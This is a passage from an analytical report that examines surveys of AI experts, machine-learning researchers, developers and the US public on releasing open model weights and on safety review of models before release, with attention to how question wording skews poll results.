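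Company positions can also seem to change faster than the views of thousands of employees probably would. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as opponents of open-model advocates and noted that labs with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Five days later, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models.

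Signing the letter committed the two companies to little. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither joined the alliance that Nvidia launched three days later, whose members are supposed to contribute security research, code and models. The letter argues against prohibiting open weights or restricting them prematurely. A Google employee could endorse all of it and still strongly agree that a lab should hold back a powerful model until it has shown that release is safe, because a lab that holds back its own model is not prohibiting open weights.

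A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he agreed with much of the letter. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His statement gives the company's position, but it is unknown how many employees share it.

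### What the staff letter shows

Individual employees did sign a different letter that month. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). An unofficial copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

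The staff letter's signatories far outnumber the 25 lab staff in the 2023 survey, but they answered a different question. The letter's central request, as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, concerns the pace of automated AI development. A signatory who wants labs to slow down might also want them to release model weights so that outsiders can examine them, or might want the weights kept closed. OpenAI publicly supported both a slowdown and open weights by endorsing the staff letter and signing the open-weights letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

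Like the Nvidia letter, the staff letter gives no rate of support, even for its own request. On the first day, 267 signatories withheld their names, and others who agreed with the letter may not have signed for fear of consequences at work. At least four of the eleven DeepMind employees named in the 2023 survey also signed the letter, which was about pacing AI development. Their survey answers on open-sourcing remain anonymous.

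## What machine-learning researchers and developers say about review, sharing and bans

Schuett and colleagues picked their experts by hand. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports an earlier survey of a much larger group, chosen mainly for having had a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. About 60% of those who answered wanted research institutions to discuss possible harms before publishing risky work. About half thought researchers should share a trained model either always or unless they had a very strong reason not to. These views are compatible, and neither concerns releasing the weights of a frontier model.

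### Who answered in 2019

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. The researchers had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large general machine-learning conferences, or had published there in 2015 and taken part in an earlier survey. The survey covered many subjects, and 373 people answered the questions about publication.

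About 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, with some working in both. A third were doctoral students. Just over half worked in North America, a third in Europe and 12% in Asia. Zhang and colleagues warn that the list may favour theoretical over applied research and may underrepresent industry researchers who build products. These industry researchers are the most likely to have to decide whether to release a model.

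### An hour's discussion before publication

Respondents first read a definition of "pre-publication review" as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever the work had some chance of adverse impacts. The lead and senior authors had to take part in the discussion, which had to last at least an hour and be capable of changing the outcome, for example by leading the authors not to publish parts of the research. Respondents then considered the burdens of review, such as the time it takes researchers, and rated this statement: "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review."

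| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20.4% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39.4% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14.5% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6.4% |

In total, 223 of 373 respondents (59.8%) agreed. (Zhang and colleagues give 59%, apparently from adding two rounded shares.) Among those with an opinion, 63.9% agreed. The question offered "I don't know" but no middle answer, so some of the 39% who "somewhat" agreed and the 19% who "somewhat" disagreed may have been nearly neutral.

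A third of these researchers disagreed in 2019, whereas in 2023 all but one of 51 experts agreed that AGI labs should review research internally before publishing it. The four-year gap and the different choice of respondents may explain some of the difference, but the proposals also differed. The 2019 statement covered every university department and came with a reminder of the downsides, while the 2023 statement was about a handful of companies trying to build AGI. A professor might support reviews at DeepMind but object to an hour's meeting about each of her own papers that could conceivably be misused.

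The review these researchers accepted is also light. The authors take part in it, nobody from outside has to, and the work doesn't have to meet any standard. As with the audits in the 2023 survey, nobody would have to withhold the work even after a serious warning. Under the independent evaluations that the Manhattan Institute proposes, or the mandatory government review that Amodei wants, the authors would no longer have full control over the decision. Researchers who agreed to an hour's discussion in 2019 might or might not support either proposal.

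Other answers in the survey suggest that support for review would depend on who did it. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2, while the government of the country where the respondent did research averaged 1.33. Researchers would therefore probably prefer a scientific body to a ministry for reviewing powerful models, although someone who distrusts a government's motives may still trust its laboratory tests.

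Respondents trusted Facebook least of the American technology companies. Facebook, now Meta, later published the weights of its Llama models. Distrust of a company doesn't clearly show what someone thinks it should do with its weights. A researcher who distrusts Meta might want it to publish its models so that it doesn't control them alone, or might object to Meta deciding by itself that a model is safe to publish.

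### Which parts of their research should authors share?

Zhang and colleagues also asked about "publicly sharing" parts of research, for example at conferences, in journals or online. Each respondent rated three of seven parts, chosen at random, from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time").

| Part of the research | Respondents | Mean (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 172 | 4.81 |
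| Results | 174 | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 161 | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 153 | 4.30 |
| Code | 143 | 3.74 |
| Training data | 173 | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 143 | 3.46 |

Nearly everyone wanted authors to describe what they did and found. Support was weaker for sharing the code, the data and the trained model, which other researchers would need to repeat the work exactly.

Of the 143 people who rated the trained model, 22% said authors must always share it, and 31% said authors need a very strong reason not to. Another 27% would encourage sharing, 11% preferred sharing but didn't consider it paramount, 8% would leave the decision entirely to the researchers, and 1% said it didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues describe 22% as the lowest figure for the seven parts, but their chart appears to show 16% for training data.

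Of the raters, 53% chose one of the two strongest answers, which imply different rules. Requiring "a very strong reason not to share" is close to release by default. Sharing "every time", which about 31 people chose, allows no exception even if the model is dangerous.

The lowest answer on the scale was indifference, and there was no option for "researchers should not share this". A researcher who thought that authors should withhold some models could have chosen the answer with "a very strong reason not to share", counting danger as such a reason, or could have left the matter to the authors. The mean of 3.46 therefore measures how strongly people favoured sharing, but not how many wanted restrictions.

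Respondents disagreed more over the trained model than over anything else on the list. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, works out at about 1.2 points for the trained model and 0.5 for the high-level description of methods. Similarly, in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, the statement on open-sourcing had the second-highest variance of the 50 statements.

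The 143 people who rated the trained model were chosen at random, so they should resemble the full 373. If about 60% of researchers supported review and 53% chose one of the two strongest answers on sharing, at least 13% must have done both, and the true figure is probably much higher. A researcher can plan to publish her model by default and still spend an hour discussing whether it should be an exception.

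Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or who wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review. Neither trait predicted how openly they thought authors should share their work. These results don't establish that researchers who worry about safety want review without secrecy, because Zhang and colleagues measured openness by averaging each person's three ratings, and only about one rating in eight was for a trained model. If these respondents were more reluctant than others to share models but equally keen to share methods and results, their average would have barely differed.

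### Differences by workplace and by place of study

| Group | Raters of the trained model | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in academia | 107 | 3.54 | 0.12 |
| Works in industry | 42 | 3.05 | 0.20 |
| First degree in Asia | 45 | 4.04 | 0.15 |
| First degree in Europe | 41 | 3.29 | 0.20 |
| First degree in North America | 34 | 3.16 | 0.18 |

Researchers in industry were about half a point less supportive of sharing trained models than those in academia. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.03 to 0.95, which barely excludes zero. This calculation treats the groups as separate, although some people belong to both. Trained models were also one of seven parts of research compared. If workplace made no difference to support for sharing any of them, at least one gap this strong would still appear a little over 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no significant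 differences between academia and industry.

The 0.88-point gap between Asia and North America is harder to attribute to chance. Its interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and it would remain significant after a correction for comparing three regions on all seven parts. People with Asian degrees did not pick higher answers throughout. Their mean for code (3.92) was almost the same as that of people with European degrees (3.94), and their mean for algorithms was the lowest of the three regions.

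China accounts for little of this difference. The 18 raters with Chinese degrees averaged 3.67, which implies an average of about 4.3 for the 27 with degrees from the rest of Asia. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and with groups this small any explanation would be a guess. The table records where people studied, and many may have worked on another continent by 2019. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about applying the average of a mostly Western sample to researchers everywhere.

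### Why a view on sharing research in 2019 is not a view on frontier models

A doctoral student in 2019 who has trained a model to identify bird species in photographs might say in a survey that authors must always share trained models. She would be stating a rule about scientific evidence, since publishing her model lets other researchers check her accuracy figures without repeating weeks of training, and a stranger could do little harm with it. She might give a very different answer about a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's software.

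The question about sharing mentioned neither capability nor danger, and respondents seem to have considered sharing separately from their worries about misuse. Elsewhere in the survey, 58% of those asked strongly opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons for its military. Yet 53% wanted authors to share trained models always or by default, even though an army can download a published model as easily as anyone else. Some people must have held both positions, presumably because they were thinking of models that an army could not use.

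During the survey, respondents could consider the well-known case of GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI withheld until a few weeks after the survey closed. Zhang and colleagues cite that release as a prime example of the controversy over publication norms, but their questions didn't name it. The largest GPT-2 was also much smaller than Kimi K3, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with 2.8 trillion.

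Release practices have also changed since 2019. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-1 with its code and weights, but that from GPT-3 onwards it and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret. A researcher who endorsed sharing in 2019 was mostly endorsing existing practice, while one who gave the same answer about a frontier model today would be calling for several of the largest labs to reverse their policy.

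A developer can also let researchers examine a model without publishing its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers and officials who applied and were approved. Björkegren recounts that the weights leaked to the public within about a week. Someone who wanted models shared so that colleagues could check them might have been content with Meta's original plan. The 2019 question was only about public sharing, so it could not distinguish that person from someone who wanted everyone to have the weights.

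Opinion may have moved in either direction since 2019. Models have become more capable of harm, but many more people now depend on published weights. Zhang and colleagues note that their survey captures one moment and that norms are still changing. The 2020 NeurIPS conference already required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. But rejecting a paper can't stop its authors from putting the weights online.

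### A poll on banning open models that could help make weapons

Unlike review and sharing norms, a ban would take the decision to release weights away from researchers and their institutions. Björkegren notes that proposals to prohibit the release of weights for sufficiently powerful systems have circulated widely, including before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. He also cites a poll by YouCongress, a website that collects opinions on policy questions, about a narrower ban. He writes that AI experts there were split on whether the ban should cover any future open model that "can be used" to make weapons of mass destruction.

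His paper is about how bond yields move when labs release open and closed models, and he mentions the poll in one sentence of background. He gives no count, so "split" could mean five experts against four or 90 against 60, which would support different conclusions.

It is also doubtful that all of these experts voted themselves. *Tackling Moloch*, a post introducing YouCongress on the forum LessWrong, explains that users can add sourced quotations from public figures, which then determine those figures' votes. According to a later update, software now searches for quotations on each new topic and people verify them. Public figures can ask to have their entries changed or deleted. The post describes the platform in general, so it doesn't show how each expert's vote in this poll was recorded, but some may never have seen the question.

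Until September 2025, the platform opened each poll with opinions that an AI system had written and attributed to notable people. The site has since removed them. Björkegren dates the poll to 2025 without giving a month, so it is unclear whether it ever contained AI-written opinions.

Even a genuine quotation can be hard to turn into a vote. Björkegren quotes several public figures on open models whose remarks illustrate this, though YouCongress may not have used them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of AI, called open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe", and most readers would readily count him in favour of a ban. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects it to become obvious that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise", but he could think that without wanting a law against it. Gary Marcus, a prominent commentator on AI policy, called the regulation of open-source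 AI "THE most important unresolved issue in the immediate term", which shows that the subject mattered to him but not which side he would take.

Tallying experts' views from quotations also leaves out anyone who has said nothing quotable. Undecided experts seldom announce that they are undecided, so a collection of quotations tends to miss people whom a questionnaire would record as "don't know". This may make the profession look more sharply divided than it is.

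Delegation could distort the total further. A YouCongress user can name delegates, whose majority decides the user's vote unless the user votes directly. Suppose nine experts vote five to four against a ban, and 30 users have each named one of the four supporters as their only delegate. The total becomes 34 to 5 in favour. Björkegren refers to experts, so he may have looked at a count that excludes other users.

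Even with a clean count, the question would be hard to interpret. On a strict reading, a model "can be used" to create such weapons if it explains chemistry competently, which would cover nearly every capable model, while a lenient reading might include only models that give a group decisive help it couldn't get elsewhere. Somebody would have to test each model to see whether the ban applied, and the question doesn't cover inconclusive results. If the ban includes doubtful models, developers could release a model only after showing that it is safe in this respect; otherwise, they could release it unless someone had proved it dangerous.

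A split on this question doesn't contradict the 84% agreement in the 2023 survey, which was about what labs should do, not what the law should forbid. If support did drop, the word "ban" may not be the reason, because the two polls also differ in their respondents, in the rule they describe and probably in how they collected answers.

### What developers' use of open models shows

Mozilla announced in 2026 that 79% of developers use open models, based on a SlashData survey of more than 950 developers. This figure measures use, so it doesn't show whether developers oppose restrictions on open weights.

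In Mozilla's report, half of the developers use both open and closed models, 29% use only open ones and 21% use only closed ones. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey apparently covers only developers who use at least one kind, and the 79% who use open models would be too high a share for developers in general. Using open models also doesn't always mean depending on them, as only 51% have put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

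The hospital security officer described earlier would be among the 79%, although she wants developers to publish a powerful model only if someone has shown it to be safe. A developer who uses only closed models might still want labs to publish their best ones, because the competition keeps his bills down. A pollster who inferred their opinions from what they use would get both wrong.

How a restriction would affect developers also depends on which models it covers. The best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leader on the capability index that Mozilla uses. A developer who works with a model of that size could support strict limits on the most powerful models without expecting to lose anything soon. The limits would affect her later if they stayed fixed and future small models reached them. She would keep the copies she already has under any rule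 on new releases.

Asked about difficulties, 26% of about 1,400 survey respondents named security, privacy or compliance concerns. The other answer options included computing costs, maintenance and documentation, so these respondents were probably thinking of their own systems and customers rather than what others might do with the same weights.

Use also varies by region. Mozilla puts adoption in China and East Asia at 89%, well ahead of the West. The 2019 survey found that researchers with Asian degrees were keener on sharing trained models, but the two surveys measured different things in different people, so these results may not be related. High adoption may reflect which models are cheap and available in a region as much as what developers there think labs should publish.

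## What the public says in polls

In September 2023, US voters who took a side opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models by two to one, but nearly a third were undecided or neutral. No known poll has repeated the question since. Pollsters ask more often about reviewing AI models before release, and in 2026 they found majorities in favour. Those questions don't mention downloadable models, so the answers reveal little about public opinion on releasing weights.

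### The 2023 question on open-sourcing

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 US voters online from 2 to 6 September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for tighter controls on AI. Of them, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*.

The poll's stated margin of error was 3.2 points, so opposition among all voters plausibly lay between 44% and 50%, short of a clear majority. Opponents led by 24 points, which is well beyond chance because the margin of error on that lead is about 5 points. Among voters who took a side, 67% were opposed.

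The remaining 30% is a large share for this poll. The announcement and the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, which covers other questions from the same survey, together give figures for both sides on nine questions. Only one of these, on whether to focus on powerful unknown threats or weaker known ones, had more voters on neither side (32%).

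Voters were much more willing to choose between keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors (65%) and providing its benefits to everyone (22%) than to take a side on open-sourcing. If every voter answered both questions, at least 18% put bad actors first without saying they opposed open-sourcing. Some of these people may not have realised that open-sourcing puts a model within anyone's reach, while others may have thought the benefits worth that risk.

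The announcement doesn't print the question, but it says the institute simplified the wording "at a slight cost of technical precision" because it thought most respondents probably wouldn't know what weights are. The loss of precision may have been more than slight. A voter who takes "open source" to mean published code might imagine outsiders inspecting a model rather than running it. TIME also equated the term with published code when it reported on a later poll by the institute, describing open-source AI as the release of a model's source code.

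### Later questions about exports and security

The institute's later polls asked about related issues but did not repeat the question. TIME reported on one from late June 2024, in which 63% of 1,040 Americans thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. According to TIME, the poll also suggested that voters may be "broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but the article gives no figure to compare with the 47% from 2023.

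The following month the institute polled nearly 1,000 people on views that Donald Trump and his allies had expressed. In the Politico newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump*, Robertson (2024) described one question as a choice between more secure models that protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that few people agree with the free-speech argument for open-source AI made by JD Vance, then the Republican vice-presidential candidate.

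The result is weaker evidence than that, because the choice assumes that openness makes models less secure. Many supporters of open weights, including the signatories of the Nvidia letter, think the opposite and would have had no suitable answer. Robertson also reported that only 31%, apparently of Trump voters rather than of everyone polled, agreed with Vance that open source is a remedy for political bias in AI. People can also favour open-sourcing for other reasons, so the 31% doesn't show a rise from the 23% who supported it in 2023.

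In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people whether Congress should "make it illegal for powerful AI models to be exported to potential US adversaries". Respondents first read arguments from both sides, which are included in *AIPI Toplines*, a list of the questions and results. Supporters warned that China's progress relies on US technology and that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks. Opponents said export controls threaten innovation, favour large companies over small ones and would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models".

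| Date | Question | For | Against | Republicans for | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries | 63% | 14% | 73% | 59% |
| January 2025 | Make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries | 63% | 15% | 66% | 62% |
| June 2026 | Limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64% | 16% | 72% | 61% |

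Only the June 2024 and January 2025 polls are close enough to compare, and overall support did not change between them. Even this comparison needs caution, because TIME paraphrased its question and did not report whether respondents read any arguments. The gap between the parties shrank from 14 points to 4, but chance could explain the change. With about 400 people from each party in each poll, its margin of error is roughly 11 points. The June 2026 question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also covers hardware, so the similar total may combine different views on chips and on models.

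A ban on exports could rule out open-weight release if the law counted publication as an export, since anyone in China can download a model that an American company has published. The 63% who supported a ban in January 2025 had read that it might threaten open-source models, but this was one clause among several arguments. Some supporters may have wanted only to stop companies from selling models to China.

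In their argument about China, the supporters also assumed that the US was ahead in AI, which many people no longer believe. In a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the US was. A third were not sure.

### Support for review before release

Polls on review measure a different opinion from the 2023 question on open-sourcing, and they find much more agreement.

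In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether "any advanced AI model should be required to demonstrate safety before they are released", a rule much like the one in the expert survey. After reading brief arguments, 65% supported the rule and 11% opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024.

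Among voters who took a side, 86% were in favour, the same share as among experts who took a side. This is limited evidence that the two groups agree, because the voters judged a requirement on developers that covered every kind of release, including through an API, while the experts judged a practice that labs should follow when open-sourcing a model. In addition, about a quarter of the voters took no side, compared with one of the 51 experts.

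The polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 Americans that month about commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Of those polled, 77% supported testing before release and 14% opposed it. Another commitment was to invest in security "to protect model weights, the most important part of an AI system", which 72% supported and 16% opposed. This question concerned theft. Respondents could support both this protection and open release, because a company can guard its weights until it decides to publish them.

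In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute polled the public on a stricter rule that would let developers release their most advanced models only after a government board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. Respondents preferred this rule to no regulation by 73% to 7%. Unlike the statement put to experts in 2023, the rule specifies who would judge compliance, but the board would still decide what counts as properly accounting for extreme risks.

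Respondents to the same poll also considered a temporary ban on building AI systems larger than any in existence until research proved they would be safe. They preferred certification to this ban by 58% to 20%, and the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. In a June 2026 poll of likely voters, with "more powerful" in place of "larger", respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rise in support nearly matches the fall in the share who were not sure, from 34% to 20%. Part of the rise may come from the sample, because likely voters may be readier to give an opinion. Both questions were about building models, so neither shows how many people would ban the release of weights.

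### The June 2026 questions on review

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about safety review of AI models in several ways on 10 and 11 June 2026. For one question, it first told respondents that some officials warn too much regulation could slow innovation, while others suggest the most advanced models may need a safety review like the one for new drugs. Respondents then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would step in mainly after problems occurred. Under "safety review", it would create a formal process for reviewing the most advanced models "before they can be widely released".

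Respondents favored safety review by 68% to 20%, with 12% not sure. The table lists this result with those from the poll's other questions on testing and review.

| Question | For review or testing | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for | Independents for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Focus on safety review, not on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
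| Formal review before wide release, not light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% | 63% |
| Required review, not voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 56% |

Of the rules in the table, the bill would let a company run its own tests, while required review means submitting the model to the government. None of the questions specifies what happens to a model that does badly. The comparison with drugs suggests that the government could refuse it, but respondents could also have understood "review" as an assessment followed by a public warning.

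A week later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults directly about letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and 81% were in favor. Even more, 89%, supported having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment.

Verasight shows no "not sure" answer for either proposal, which leaves people without a view little choice but to pick a side. It did offer that answer when it asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, and 35% chose it, while 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies. The questions differ, but the 35% suggests that some of the 81% do not feel strongly about their answer.

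### Whether the 68% covers open-weight models

None of the institute's June 2026 questions mentions open-weight or open-source models. The question about wide release literally covers them, because publishing the weights is the widest form of release. But respondents who know AI mainly as ChatGPT may have pictured a company launching a new version of its chatbot.

Respondents also had to decide which models are "the most advanced", and anyone who counted only the leading models would have excluded most open ones. The question doesn't mention foreign developers either. Moonshot AI can publish a model from China without submitting it to the US government, and voters who wanted every powerful model reviewed might not have considered how the government would review models like that.

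Mentioning weights could have shifted the answers either way. Under light-touch oversight, the government steps in after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to withdraw a published model. Voters who knew this might have favoured review more strongly. But they might have been more lenient if they had heard that hospitals and universities rely on downloadable models.

The distinction mattered that August, when the administration told developers that its tests would not cover open-weight models. A voter who wanted formal review in June might see this as a loophole or a sensible exception. The June results don't show which view is more common.

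### Polls from organisations with no stake in the dispute

The AI Policy Institute wants stricter rules, so it is useful to check its polls against those from pollsters without a position on AI policy. Those pollsters' results support the finding that most Americans want more oversight of AI, but their published results do not include a figure on open weights.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland came closest to testing whether people still support review after hearing the arguments against it. In the summer of 2025 it gave 1,202 adults a briefing and five arguments on each side of a proposal to require tests of AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

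Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against the testing proposal at least somewhat convincing, and between 77% and 84% said the same of each argument for it. After hearing the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for this kind of testing evidently doesn't depend on people being unaware of the objections.

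However, this rule covers how people use AI. If a bank built a loan-scoring program on a downloaded model, the program would have to pass the tests, but the model's weights could stay online for everyone. Someone could therefore be among the 79% and still favour release by default.

Older polls that made the same comparison to drug regulation found less agreement. According to AI Impacts' list, 55% of respondents to a Monmouth University telephone poll in January 2023 wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the government regulates drugs and medical devices, and 41% did not. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a very similar question online that April and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Three months of news would not easily explain a gap that large, although OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls.

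In 2026 the independent pollsters mostly asked about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability-sample survey of 1,320 adults, in which 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's figure for formal review is also 68%, but people who want the government to do more don't necessarily want it to review models. The Annenberg survey has no question about weights or about review before release.

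In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 80% of registered voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

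Most Americans fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more fear that people will use models to harm others, according to a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Misuse by people is also the worry that critics of open weights raise most often. But a person can misuse a model through an API too, so this fear could lead someone to want tighter control of every model, open or closed. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI development completely.

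No known poll measured public opinion on the open-weights dispute while it was going on. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, about a week before the Nvidia letter, and CBS News began on 16 September, six weeks after the news of the exemption for open-weight models. When officials and companies argued about open weights that summer, the last direct measure of public opinion on the subject was almost three years old.

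Pollsters have also asked the direct question about open weights only in the United States. GovAI, whose researchers ran the 2023 expert survey, has polled both Europeans and Americans, but asked them whether AI "requires careful management". In the US, 91% agreed in 2023, up from 83% in 2018. Hardly anyone on either side of the open-weights debate would disagree with that statement.

### Party, age and familiarity with AI

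The announcement of the 2023 poll does not break down answers to the open-sourcing question by party or age, so comparisons between groups have to rely on the questions about exports, review and regulation.

Neither party consistently favors review more than the other. In a June 2026 poll, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose formal review over light-touch oversight. The parties were equally likely to support the bill requiring safety tests, and Republicans were 9 points more likely to support testing for national-security risks. The poll included about 350 people from each party, so the margin of error on a gap between them is 9 or 10 points, including the effect of weighting. The 12-point gap is therefore probably real, but the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

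The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls. The institute's own topline results show wider gaps, including 12 points on formal review and 17 points on a choice between banning more powerful systems and having no regulation (73% of Democrats chose the ban, compared with 56% of Republicans). Majorities of both parties still chose the stricter option each time.

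Partisan gaps are wider when pollsters ask people to judge how things are going now. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Some of these answers may reflect people's opinions of the Republican president, who opposes slowing AI down. Those opinions are less likely to affect answers about a specific rule for AI companies.

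In the Maryland survey, 63% of independents favoured testing, compared with 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Independents were also less likely to have read or heard at least some news of recent AI developments (53%, compared with more than 70% in each party). Their lower awareness and lower support may be connected, but independents differ from partisans in other ways, and the survey doesn't separate the causes.

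Age makes a clear difference to some questions and almost none to others.

| Pollster | Opinion | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65+) |
| Fox News, 2026 | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 66% (under 30) | 88% (65+) |
| Verasight, 2026 | Independent review before deployment | 84% (18–29) | 94% (65+) |
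| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Tests for AI that makes important decisions | 84% (18–34) | 80% (65+) |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Government has done too little | 74% (18–29) | 70% (65+) |

Young people seem to give caution less priority than older people do, but they seem no more satisfied with what the government has done. The largest known difference on review is in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. With a few hundred people in that age group, the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

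Verasight's results count against distrust of government as an explanation. Adults under 30 were more likely than average to want the government to have the final say over AI companies (58% compared with 49%). They were also less likely to be unsure.

None of these polls shows how knowledge of AI affects views on open weights. The closest substitute is how much people use AI. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used AI in the past month, a difference within the margin of error. Use would also be a poor guide to technical knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without learning what weights are.

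Few Americans have knowingly used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is one of the best-known developers of open-weight models. Verasight found that 31% had heard of DeepSeek, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Of those who knew at least one AI tool, 3% had used DeepSeek in the past month. Some others will have used an open-weight model without knowing it, because companies that build products on these models don't have to tell their customers.

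## How the wording of the question shapes the answer

No known survey has randomly assigned people to different wordings of a question about open weights, so nobody has measured how much the wording changes the answers. Experiments on other subjects give a rough idea. In some, changing a few words shifted answers by more than 20 percentage points. An effect that large would still leave most experts in the 2023 survey opposed to releasing powerful models that haven't been shown to be safe, but it could eliminate a narrower majority.

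### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) reviews three explanations for acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with survey statements. The tendency may be part of someone's personality, come from a difference in status between respondent and surveyor, or be a shortcut for people who don't know how to answer.

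To measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, researchers asked people in the United States and China 53 questions. Each respondent saw either the original version of a question or a reversed one, chosen at random. Without acquiescence, about as many people should endorse the original as reject the reversed version. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the original than rejected the reversed version.

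One of their questions resembles the statements in AI surveys because it concerns what people should do. In the original version, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat. When the statement said that candidates need not accept one, only 52% disagreed. Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence raises the first figure by as much as it lowers the second. If *s* is the share who really hold the opinion and *a* is the effect of acquiescence, then

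$$s + a = 80, \quad s - a = 52, \quad \text{so } s = 66 \text{ and } a = 14.$$

The size of the effect varied widely. In one version, 64% of respondents endorsed the claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails shortly before the 2016 election, compared with 22% in the other. The versions hardly differed on whether China's government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Some of the effect may also come from careless respondents. A follow-up, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, attributes a relationship in the original results to inattentive and fraudulent answers, which attention checks had not fully removed.

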